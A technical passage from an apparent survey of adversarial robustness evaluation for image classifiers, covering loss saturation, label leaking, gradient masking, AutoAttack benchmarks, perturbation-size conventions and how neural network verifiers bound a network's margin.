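Its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, and a positive value means a wrong label. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that their attacks completely broke defensive distillation, then a prominent defence. Distillation divides the scores by a large constant during training and removes it afterwards, which enlarges the scores much as in the example. Targeted attacks also avoid saturation. When p_y is close to 1, the gradient of the loss for a wrong class k is roughly ∇f_y − ∇f_k, however small p_k is.

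Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated saturation on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no decision, restored much of the attack's strength. On the full test set, the network's clean accuracy was 81.30 per cent. At ε = 0.031, a strong cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 79.67 per cent, and a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22 per cent.

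Scaling up all the scores also increases the margin, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the negative of the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5.0 and the next two classes score 3.8 and 2.0, the DLR loss is −1.2/3.0 = −0.4, and multiplying every score by a hundred doesn't change it.

### Label leaking

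A network trained on FGSM pictures can classify them even more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues found this effect, which they called label leaking, while training Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. In every batch of 32 training pictures, they replaced 16 with perturbed versions computed from the network's current weights. Each perturbed picture got its own random ε of up to 16 grey levels, because networks trained at one fixed ε had become robust only to that value. They trained one network on FGSM pictures and another on one-step least-likely-class pictures, for 150,000 steps each, then tested each on 50,000 validation pictures using the same attack as in its training.

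| Attack in training and test | Clean | 2 grey levels | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At 8 grey levels, the FGSM network's accuracy was 12.1 percentage points higher on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. The attack must have changed at least that share of the pictures from a wrong label to the right one. An evaluator who counts an attacked picture as correct only if the original was also classified correctly would never see a figure above the clean accuracy of 76.6 per cent, and could easily overlook the leak.

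According to Kurakin and colleagues, this happens because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and applies a very simple, predictable transformation, so the network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label, and also when it took many steps. They advised evaluators to compute one-step attacks from the predicted label or a target class instead. They also found that the MNIST network Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM pictures in 2014 leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because ordinary errors under attack far outnumbered these cases.

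### Gradient masking

One-step accuracy remained unreliable even without the leak. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on images made with the one-step least-likely-class attack, which raised its accuracy under that attack, at 16 grey levels, from 29.5 to 73.9 per cent. Under the iterated version of the attack, its accuracy was 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for ordinary training.

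Training on pictures from a one-step attack can reduce the loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss can bend so sharply around each training picture that the gradient leads to a harmless spot, which is called gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that masking minimizes the one-step training loss, even though a linear approximation no longer predicts the loss nearby. A random start gets past much of this protection, and Wiyatno and colleagues report that masking accounts for most of the robustness that one-step training appears to give. The network can also switch to masking abruptly during training. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes this collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the network.

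Masking also arises without one-step training, and for a few years it made many defences look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each paper had set. The other two defences used adversarial training.

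The attacks addressed three causes of masking. Some defences contained a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels. The attackers ran that step as usual but replaced it with a smooth substitute during backpropagation. Other defences changed each picture at random, so the gradient varied from run to run, and the attackers averaged it over many runs. Where a very long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode, they changed variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

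### AutoAttack

Each of these repairs needed an expert who understood the defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting it, and in 2020 they published AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps. APGD is a version of PGD with momentum that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture so far.
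- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and one rival. It also takes 100 steps for each of nine rivals.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 runs of the network and no gradients, so masking cannot mislead it.

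An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. With these budgets, running all four on one image takes roughly 1,900 gradients and 5,000 further runs of the network, compared with a single gradient for FGSM.

APGD fixes a weakness in how people had used PGD. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Combining the four attacks matters as well, because each fails badly on some network. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on the same network. At its worst, the cross-entropy attack overstated accuracy by 89 percentage points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points off. On all nine MNIST networks, Square Attack alone gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported.

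The defence in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. The paper warned that one-step training on ImageNet, with perturbations of 16 grey levels, suffered severely from label leaking and gradient masking. It reported 58.6 per cent accuracy under attack for its CIFAR-10 network, and cross-entropy APGD gave almost the same figure, 59.09 per cent. APGD with the DLR loss and five random starts lowered accuracy to 40.33 per cent, and targeting each of the nine other classes in turn lowered it to 33.61 per cent. All four attacks together left 29.35 per cent, about half the reported figure.

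Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent defence papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported for every network but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the original evaluation had found an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did, using 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per picture. Croce and Hein also tested defences with random components, averaging each gradient over 20 runs except where the randomness had little influence. The accuracies they measured were lower than all nine reported figures, seven by more than 10 points.

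AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein presented it as a minimum test for new defences. The public leaderboard RobustBench evaluates networks with AutoAttack and also lists the lowest accuracy found by any other attack. One network on the list keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes its gradients erratic. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50 per cent, and 30 restarts of Square Attack plus one more run of cross-entropy APGD reduced it further to 7.40 per cent.

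Researchers also sometimes trim the test to reduce computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images. Its reported accuracies were about half a point higher than those on RobustBench.

### One network under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

FGSM still appears in current papers, usually as the weakest of several tests. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, lists it beside two versions of PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) shows how much results differ between tests for a single CIFAR-10 network, trained with a widely used method on FGSM images generated from a random start.

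| Attack | Gradients per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.69% |
| FGSM | 1 | 62.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 47.66% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 46.29% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 50 | 45.96% |
| AutoAttack | about 1,900 | 42.80% |

RobustBench lists similar figures for the method's original network at ε = 8/255, with 83.34 per cent accuracy on clean images and 43.21 per cent under AutoAttack.

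FGSM overstates robust accuracy by at least 19.2 percentage points. Ten steps of PGD remove 14.3 of those points, and another forty steps remove only 1.7. AutoAttack removes 3.2 more, probably because of its different losses and search methods more than its larger number of gradients, since the extra PGD steps achieved so little.

The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack varies between networks, so an evaluator can't correct a PGD result by subtracting a few points. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, with more than twenty methods and no extra data. Under 50-step PGD, a fast method called LIET reached 55.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.17 for a strong version of PGD training. Under AutoAttack, LIET fell slightly behind, with 49.99 per cent to PGD training's 50.49. For a method called ELLE, average accuracy fell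 from 47.19 per cent under 50-step PGD to 32.46 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. One possible explanation for that spread is that one of the three networks had collapsed and PGD had largely failed to reveal it.

### The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10

Researchers usually compete for the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. An ordinarily trained network on RobustBench scores 0.0 per cent, and the network that Madry and colleagues trained with PGD scores 44.04 per cent. In April 2026 the leaderboard's top entry was WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network from 2024, with 93.68 per cent clean accuracy and 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack. Its training used 300 million synthetic pictures. Pan and Yao caution that synthetic data on this scale can make the separation between training and test pictures less clear, and so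 make robustness look better than it is.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust network, with 75.28 per cent robust accuracy. MeanSparse is the same WideResNet-94-16 with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal activations. RobustBench ranks it second, because an attack that replaces this operation with a smooth substitute during backpropagation lowers its accuracy to 73.10 per cent. Under AutoAttack alone, the addition seems to gain 1.6 points, but under the adapted attack the modified network does slightly worse than the original, so the apparent gain was probably gradient masking.

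The highest accuracy under AutoAttack reported in 2025 or 2026 appears to be 74.97 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 95.76 per cent. Wu, Song and colleagues reported it in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, for a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They trained it for 10,000 epochs with the help of 50 million synthetic pictures. They measured the figure themselves, and RobustBench did not list it in April 2026. However, their network is a standard transformer with no added operation to disrupt the gradients, so there is less reason than with MeanSparse to expect a large drop under an adapted attack.

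## How the size of the perturbation changes the result

Most of the results in the previous section are for one perturbation size, 8/255 on CIFAR-10. At another size, all of these numbers would change, and the networks might rank in a different order.

### What a value of ε means

The same ε can describe a harmless change or a drastic one, depending on the norm, the pixel scale and the data set. For a perturbation δ of a picture with n values,

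$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left side holds because the Euclidean length is at least as large as any single entry. The right side holds because δ has n entries, and the square of each is at most the square of the largest. It becomes an equality when every value moves by the same amount, which is how a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture comes to a length of 1.74:

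$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{8}{255} = 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74$$

These inequalities also convert an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ certificate. A proof that covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 length up to r also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to r/√n. For CIFAR-10 and r = 0.5, that is 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels. The converted certificate covers far fewer perturbations than the original, which also allows a single value to change by 0.5, or half the brightness range, while the other 3,071 stay the same. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids that change but allows every value to change by 8/255 at once, which has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so the limits alone don't determine which one will give a network the lower accuracy.

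The number that describes a perturbation's size also depends on the pixel scale. A change of eight grey levels is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.063 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many programs also subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation before the picture enters the network. If the pixels were first scaled from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25, eight grey levels become 0.125.

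How much a given change matters depends on the data set. On MNIST, an ε of 0.3 can darken a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lighten an inked one from 1 to 0.7, but rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 undoes both changes. A photograph's content depends on intermediate values, so the same ε, about 76 grey levels on a 0–255 scale, can wipe out most of the detail.

### The customary values

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used a perturbation size of 0.25 on MNIST. In 2017, Madry and colleagues chose 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and later work kept both values so that results stayed comparable. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) limited the perturbation to 16 grey levels in most of their ImageNet experiments. They reasoned that people see such a perturbation as slight noise, if they see it at all, and that attacks already succeed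 often within that limit.

Work on proofs tends to use smaller values of ε, because a verifier's bounds get looser as the box grows. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses 1/255 for ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The best way to train a network also depends on ε. The second paper leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of one comparison because the best results at that size have long come from a different family of methods, which limits how fast a network's scores can change.

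Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of a picture, usually certifies robustness to perturbations up to a given ℓ2 length. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares its method with smoothing at ℓ2 lengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 and 2.0 on ImageNet. The table below converts the usual limits into an equal change to every value in the picture.

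| Data set | Limit | Grey levels per value | ℓ2 length of that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 25.5 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 1 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | ℓ2, 1.0 | 0.66 | 1.0 |

An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 is too small for every value in an ImageNet picture to change by even one grey level.

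### Accuracy as a function of ε

True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. The box for a larger ε contains the box for a smaller one, so an image that is robust at the larger ε is also robust at the smaller.

Each image has a critical size, the size of the smallest perturbation that brings its margin to zero or below:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : m(x+\delta)\le 0\}$$

An image's critical size is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, or 0 if the network misclassifies the original image. True robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of images whose critical size exceeds ε. As ε increases from 0, this share starts at clean accuracy and drops each time ε reaches another image's critical size.

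If critical sizes are spread evenly just above zero, the number of new errors will at first be proportional to ε. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported something close to this with FGSM. At small ε, the errors of several ImageNet networks, including adversarially trained ones, followed power laws in ε with a similar form. In two further experiments the exponents were 0.99 and 1.2, where 1 would mean exact proportionality.

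At larger sizes the FGSM curve can flatten or even turn upwards, because the attack tests only one picture per ε and can overshoot a failure closer to the original. Label leaking can also raise the curve for networks trained on FGSM pictures. Kurakin and colleagues give these accuracies for ordinarily trained copies of Inception v3, with ε in grey levels:

| Attack | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
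| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When ε increases from 2 to 16 grey levels, the network's accuracy falls by only four points under FGSM but drops nearly to zero under the iterated attack. The two rows come from separate training runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that FGSM overstates robust accuracy by at least 17 points at 2 grey levels and at least 36 at 16.

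An evaluator can remove the rises from an FGSM curve by counting any picture misclassified at a small ε as a failure at every larger ε. This is valid because the perturbed picture that caused the error also lies in all the larger boxes. The corrected curve never rises, and it is a tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy. The correction takes little computation because the gradient at the original picture does not depend on ε, so one backpropagation is enough for all sizes, and each size needs only one more run of the network.

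### The 63 to 69 per cent figure

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports an FGSM error of 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or 0.008 to 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is measured over all attacked pictures, including those whose originals the network had misclassified. Since the ordinarily trained networks already misclassified 22 or 23 per cent of clean pictures, the attack added only about 40 to 47 percentage points.

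Kurakin and colleagues' earlier paper, "Adversarial examples in the physical world", measured the accuracy of Inception v3 under FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, for ε from 2 to 128. Even the smallest perturbation halved accuracy, which then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. The paper's explanation is that FGSM adds noise in proportion to ε, which eventually makes the picture unrecognisable even to people. This explains the final decline but not the plateau, which fits better with the curvature of the loss. Once the easily fooled pictures have changed label, a larger step in the same direction fools few others.

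Figures for other networks are quite different. A chapter in *Information Security and Privacy in the Digital World* (2024) reports FGSM errors as high as 97.00 per cent for ResNet-34, 95.46 for GoogLeNet and 94.42 for DenseNet-161. The error grew until ε reached 0.08 to 0.09, which is 20 to 23 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about five if ε applies after the usual rescaling of ImageNet pictures. Without knowing the scale, readers cannot place these results on the curve for Inception v3.

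### Proven, undecided and broken

For one correctly classified image, a verifier and an attack together divide the possible values of ε into three ranges. The verifier has proved robustness in the lowest range, and the attack has found a counterexample that applies throughout the highest. Neither has succeeded in the middle range, which contains the critical size. A proof at one size also holds for every smaller size, and a counterexample also holds for every larger one, so the ranges can't interleave.

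Bisection finds two edges: the largest perturbation at which the verifier can prove the image safe, and the smallest at which the attack succeeds. Suppose an attack succeeds at 16 grey levels. The evaluator next tries 8, where the attack succeeds with a picture whose largest change is 7 levels, so the image is broken from 7 upwards. The verifier then finds a proof at 3.5, halfway between 0 and 7. Neither test succeeds at 5.25, so the evaluator now searches for each edge separately. The verifier fails at 4.4 and succeeds at 3.9, while the attack succeeds at 6.1. The image is now proven safe up to 3.9 levels, broken from 6.1, and undecided between them.

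Each bisection query halves the range of perturbation sizes that can contain the threshold, so seven queries narrow a range of 16 grey levels to an eighth of a level. Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one size also succeeds at every larger size, and that a proof that holds at one size can also be found at every smaller size. FGSM can break an image at 3 levels and fail at 8, so bisection with FGSM may overestimate the threshold. Stronger attacks make this less likely. A complete verifier with a time limit has a similar problem, because it may run out of time before finding a proof that exists.

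Verification usually takes longest near the critical size. Far below it, the first rough bound on the margin is already positive and the verifier can stop, while far above it an attack quickly finds a counterexample. Close to the critical size, the smallest margin in the box is near zero, so only a very tight bound can decide the result. Leading verifiers tighten their bounds by splitting the problem into subproblems. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five networks, compared with the single node needed when the first bound is enough.

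The same pattern appears when ε is fixed and the images vary, because ε then lies at a different distance from each image's critical size. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, built on networks with certified training, the successful tools found two counterexamples in 1.4 to 29 seconds and one proof in 3 to 7 seconds. Two other proofs took 298 and 481 seconds, and only one tool completed them. On many other instances, no tool reached a verdict.

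### A sweep from 2026

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) measured how proof rates change with ε. Their system first tries FGSM and iterated FGSM, then computes a bound for the images on which both attacks fail, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. They tested small networks of about 191,000 parameters on 512 random test images for each ε. Each group of three networks had one with ordinary training, one with PGD training, and one with interval bound propagation (IBP) training, which lowers a provable bound on the loss. The table gives the percentage of images the system verified.

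| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP | 18 | 47 | 77 | 78 | 75 |
| PGD | 30 | 43 | 63 | 65 | 60 |

| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82 | 55 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| IBP | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 58 |

For both IBP and PGD, the MNIST figures can't all come from one network. A proof at 0.08 also holds at 0.01, so a network with 78 per cent of its pictures verified at 0.08 must have at least about 78 per cent verified at 0.01, but the table gives 18. Sampling 512 pictures produces an error of about two points, far less than the 60-point gap. The columns may come from different networks, since the released IBP models for MNIST were trained with perturbation sizes of 0.01 and 0.15, although the paper gives 1/255 for its experiment.

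The CIFAR-10 rates fall as ε grows, as they should, but the 94 per cent figure is probably not certified accuracy. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and a network with 191,000 parameters is very unlikely to reach 94 per cent clean accuracy when the very large network at the top of RobustBench reaches 93.68 per cent. The percentages may instead count all pictures whose label stays constant, right or wrong, or they may be calculated only over pictures that the network had classified correctly.

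The perturbations are also very small. In the first two CIFAR-10 columns, each pixel value can change by at most about half a grey level, so the proof covers only changes too small for an 8-bit image file to store. The last column uses 0.008, which is close to the customary 2/255.

Deshmukh and colleagues report that attacks succeeded on 40 per cent of MNIST pictures at ε = 0.1, and elsewhere that attacks removed 60 to 80 per cent before verification. The 40 per cent can't be for the IBP network, because 75 per cent of its pictures are proven robust at that size and an attack can't succeed on those. If it is for the PGD network, where 60 per cent are proven robust, no pictures were left undecided. Running the attack first cut the average time per picture from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. The average rose only from 0.15 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 0.24 at 0.1, so it shows no sign of the long searches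 that complete verifiers carry out near the critical size.

### Distance between classes

For a large enough ε, no useful classifier can be robust. At ε = 0.5, the box around every picture contains the grey picture whose values are all 0.5. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so it can be both correct and robust only on pictures of that class, which limits true robust accuracy to 10 per cent on ten equally common classes.

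In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the perturbation size at which such conflicts begin in real data. For every training picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label, measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of the ImageNet classes.

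| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 27 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 23 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures.

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations smaller than r, half that distance. Let d_j(x) be the distance from x to the nearest picture of class j, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest distance. A picture of class y has d_y = 0 and d_j ≥ 2r for every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so d_y stays below r, every other distance stays above r, and the label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust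 networks lose clean accuracy because of current training methods rather than the data.

The proof assumes that the classifier knows every picture that could occur. With only a training set, the classifier becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can lie closer to one from another class than to any from its own, even when the classes are well separated. The distance between classes is also a poor guide to what size of perturbation to use in training. In experiments on random corruptions, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the best training size for overall accuracy was about twice what the separation suggested on two-dimensional data, but less than a fifth of what it suggested on CIFAR-10.

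### Perturbations that change the true class

Even when the pictures in a data set are far apart, the space between them can contain pictures that people would assign to a different class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such pictures by altering MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their program took a digit, found the closest training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it within the allowed ε. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent agreed on a new label.

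| ε | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A robust network is supposed to ignore every change within ε, including changes that alter the label people would give the picture. One published network had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at ε = 0.4. It kept the original test label on 96 per cent of the 100 automated pictures for that size, but agreed with the human labels on only 63 per cent. On the hand-made pictures, it agreed with the human labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed a label that people no longer considered right.

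More robust networks failed in this way more often. When a perturbation of ε = 0.3 had changed the class people saw in a picture, an undefended network agreed with the new label in 33 per cent of cases, while a network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 never did. Even training at ε below 0.1 increased the vulnerability. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST is so tidy that networks can rely on features that are robust but irrelevant to people. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is robust to changes of 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, but networks trained at large ε still did worse than the undefended one.

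The 150 altered pictures are too few to establish exact rates, but a handful is enough to show that an ε of 0.4 is too large for MNIST. The customary 0.3 is doubtful too, although it is well below the limit of 0.369 that follows from the distance between classes. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers, which is close to the 27 grey levels that Yang and colleagues' measurement allows. On ImageNet, 16/255 can be enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. The usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is well below all three values.

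### Overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that there is a limit even at small sizes, because some pictures have no certain label. A blurred photograph of an animal's back may show a cat or a dog. The error rate of the best possible classifier on such data is the Bayes error,

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_k p(y=k \mid x)\Big]$$

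Their definition of robustness requires the correct label for everything that can occur in the box. A picture that can occur with two different labels fails this requirement, so the robust error is at least the share of pictures with an uncertain label. With K classes and a Bayes error of β, this share is at least βK/(K−1), because the best guess for a picture is right with a probability of at least 1/K. For ten classes and a Bayes error of 9 per cent, at least 10 per cent of pictures can't be robust. Pictures within ε of an uncertain one also fail, so the lower bound on the robust error rises as ε grows.

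For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best method had reached a certified accuracy of 62.84 per cent by 2023, and the 2026 competition reports 66.04 per cent. The competition figure is only 1.45 points below the calculated upper limit of 67.49 per cent.

The limit of 67.49 per cent is an uncertain estimate. Zhang and Sun had to estimate how the classes overlap from a finite set of pictures with 3,072 values each. Their method spreads each picture into a small cloud, and in so many dimensions the estimated overlap depends heavily on the cloud's width. They also acknowledge that certified accuracy, as researchers normally measure it, could exceed the limit, because a verifier checks only that the label stays the same as the original picture's. Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes closer than 54 grey levels, so at 2/255 the boxes around training pictures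 of different classes do not overlap. Some pictures are surely ambiguous, so the true limit is below 100 per cent, but a better network could well exceed 67.49 per cent on the actual test set.

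## How a verifier proves that no perturbation works

Whether a network is robust at an image x depends on one number, the smallest margin in the box of allowed perturbations:

$$m^*(x) = \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m(x')$$

A verifier computes a lower bound on m\*, the smallest margin over the box, so a positive bound proves that no perturbation in the box causes a misclassification. An attack can't prove this because it only finds margins at or above m\*. With ten classes, a verifier usually computes a lower bound on f_y − f_j over the box for each of the nine wrong classes j, then takes the lowest of the nine bounds.

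A verifier can return three verdicts:

- Proven: its lower bound on the margin is positive.
- Violated: it has found a picture in the box whose margin is zero or negative.
- Unknown: its lower bound is not positive, but it has no counterexample either, or it has run out of time.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can be sound without being useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query never proves a false claim. It is harder to make a verifier that is also complete, meaning that it eventually settles every query. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) requires verification techniques to provide provable guarantees for their answers, which excludes attacks.

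Most "unknown" results from incomplete verifiers are caused by approximation. These verifiers replace the exact set of values that a layer can produce with a larger set of a simpler shape. The larger set contains every value that can occur, so a proof for it also holds for the network. But it also contains values that cannot occur, and if some of these give a negative margin, the proof fails even if the network is safe.

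An experiment in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of approximation can matter. It concerned small changes to the weights of an MNIST network rather than to the pixels of an image, but the reasoning is the same. For one size of change to one layer, the paper's method proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their label, while an older method proved this for only 13. Both methods left the other images undecided, so the older method failed to decide at least 56 images that were safe.

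### A network with two inputs

The main methods are easiest to compare on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which may take any value, so clipping plays no part. Both start at 0. The network has two hidden units:

$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.5), \qquad m = h_1 - 8h_2 - 2$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, turns negative inputs into 0. At the starting point, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0, and the margin is 1, so the classification is correct.

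If each input can change by up to ε, s can take any value from −2ε to 2ε. As long as s stays above −3, the margin has two straight pieces:

$$m = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if } s \le 0.5\\ 5 - 7s & \text{if } s \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

At the starting point, raising either input raises the margin. FGSM therefore lowers both to reach (−ε, −ε), where the margin is 1 − 2ε. The attack produces a wrong label only when ε exceeds 0.5.

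From the starting point, the margin at first rises toward the opposite corner, (ε, ε). Once s passes 0.5, h₂ becomes active and the margin falls seven times as fast as it rose, reaching zero at s = 5/7, where ε = 5/14, or about 0.357. This value of ε is the true radius, below which no perturbation works. Above it, the corner (ε, ε) is a counterexample, so the network is not robust, but FGSM still fails for any ε between 0.357 and 0.5.

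### Why the exact problem is hard

The small network has only one bend inside the box, so its lowest margin is easy to find. A large network may have thousands of ReLUs that are on for some inputs in the box and off for others, and each combination can give a different linear function.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one in time polynomial in the formula's length. If a network can encode any such formula, a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

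Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof by Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues had added a small group of ReLUs to force every input close to 0 or 1, but it also allowed all the values in between. They had also argued that a guessed input can be checked by running the network, without showing that a suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each ReLU is on. That leaves a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time.

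They also showed that one hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard. Give the network one input x_i for each of the n variables in the formula, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and let it compute

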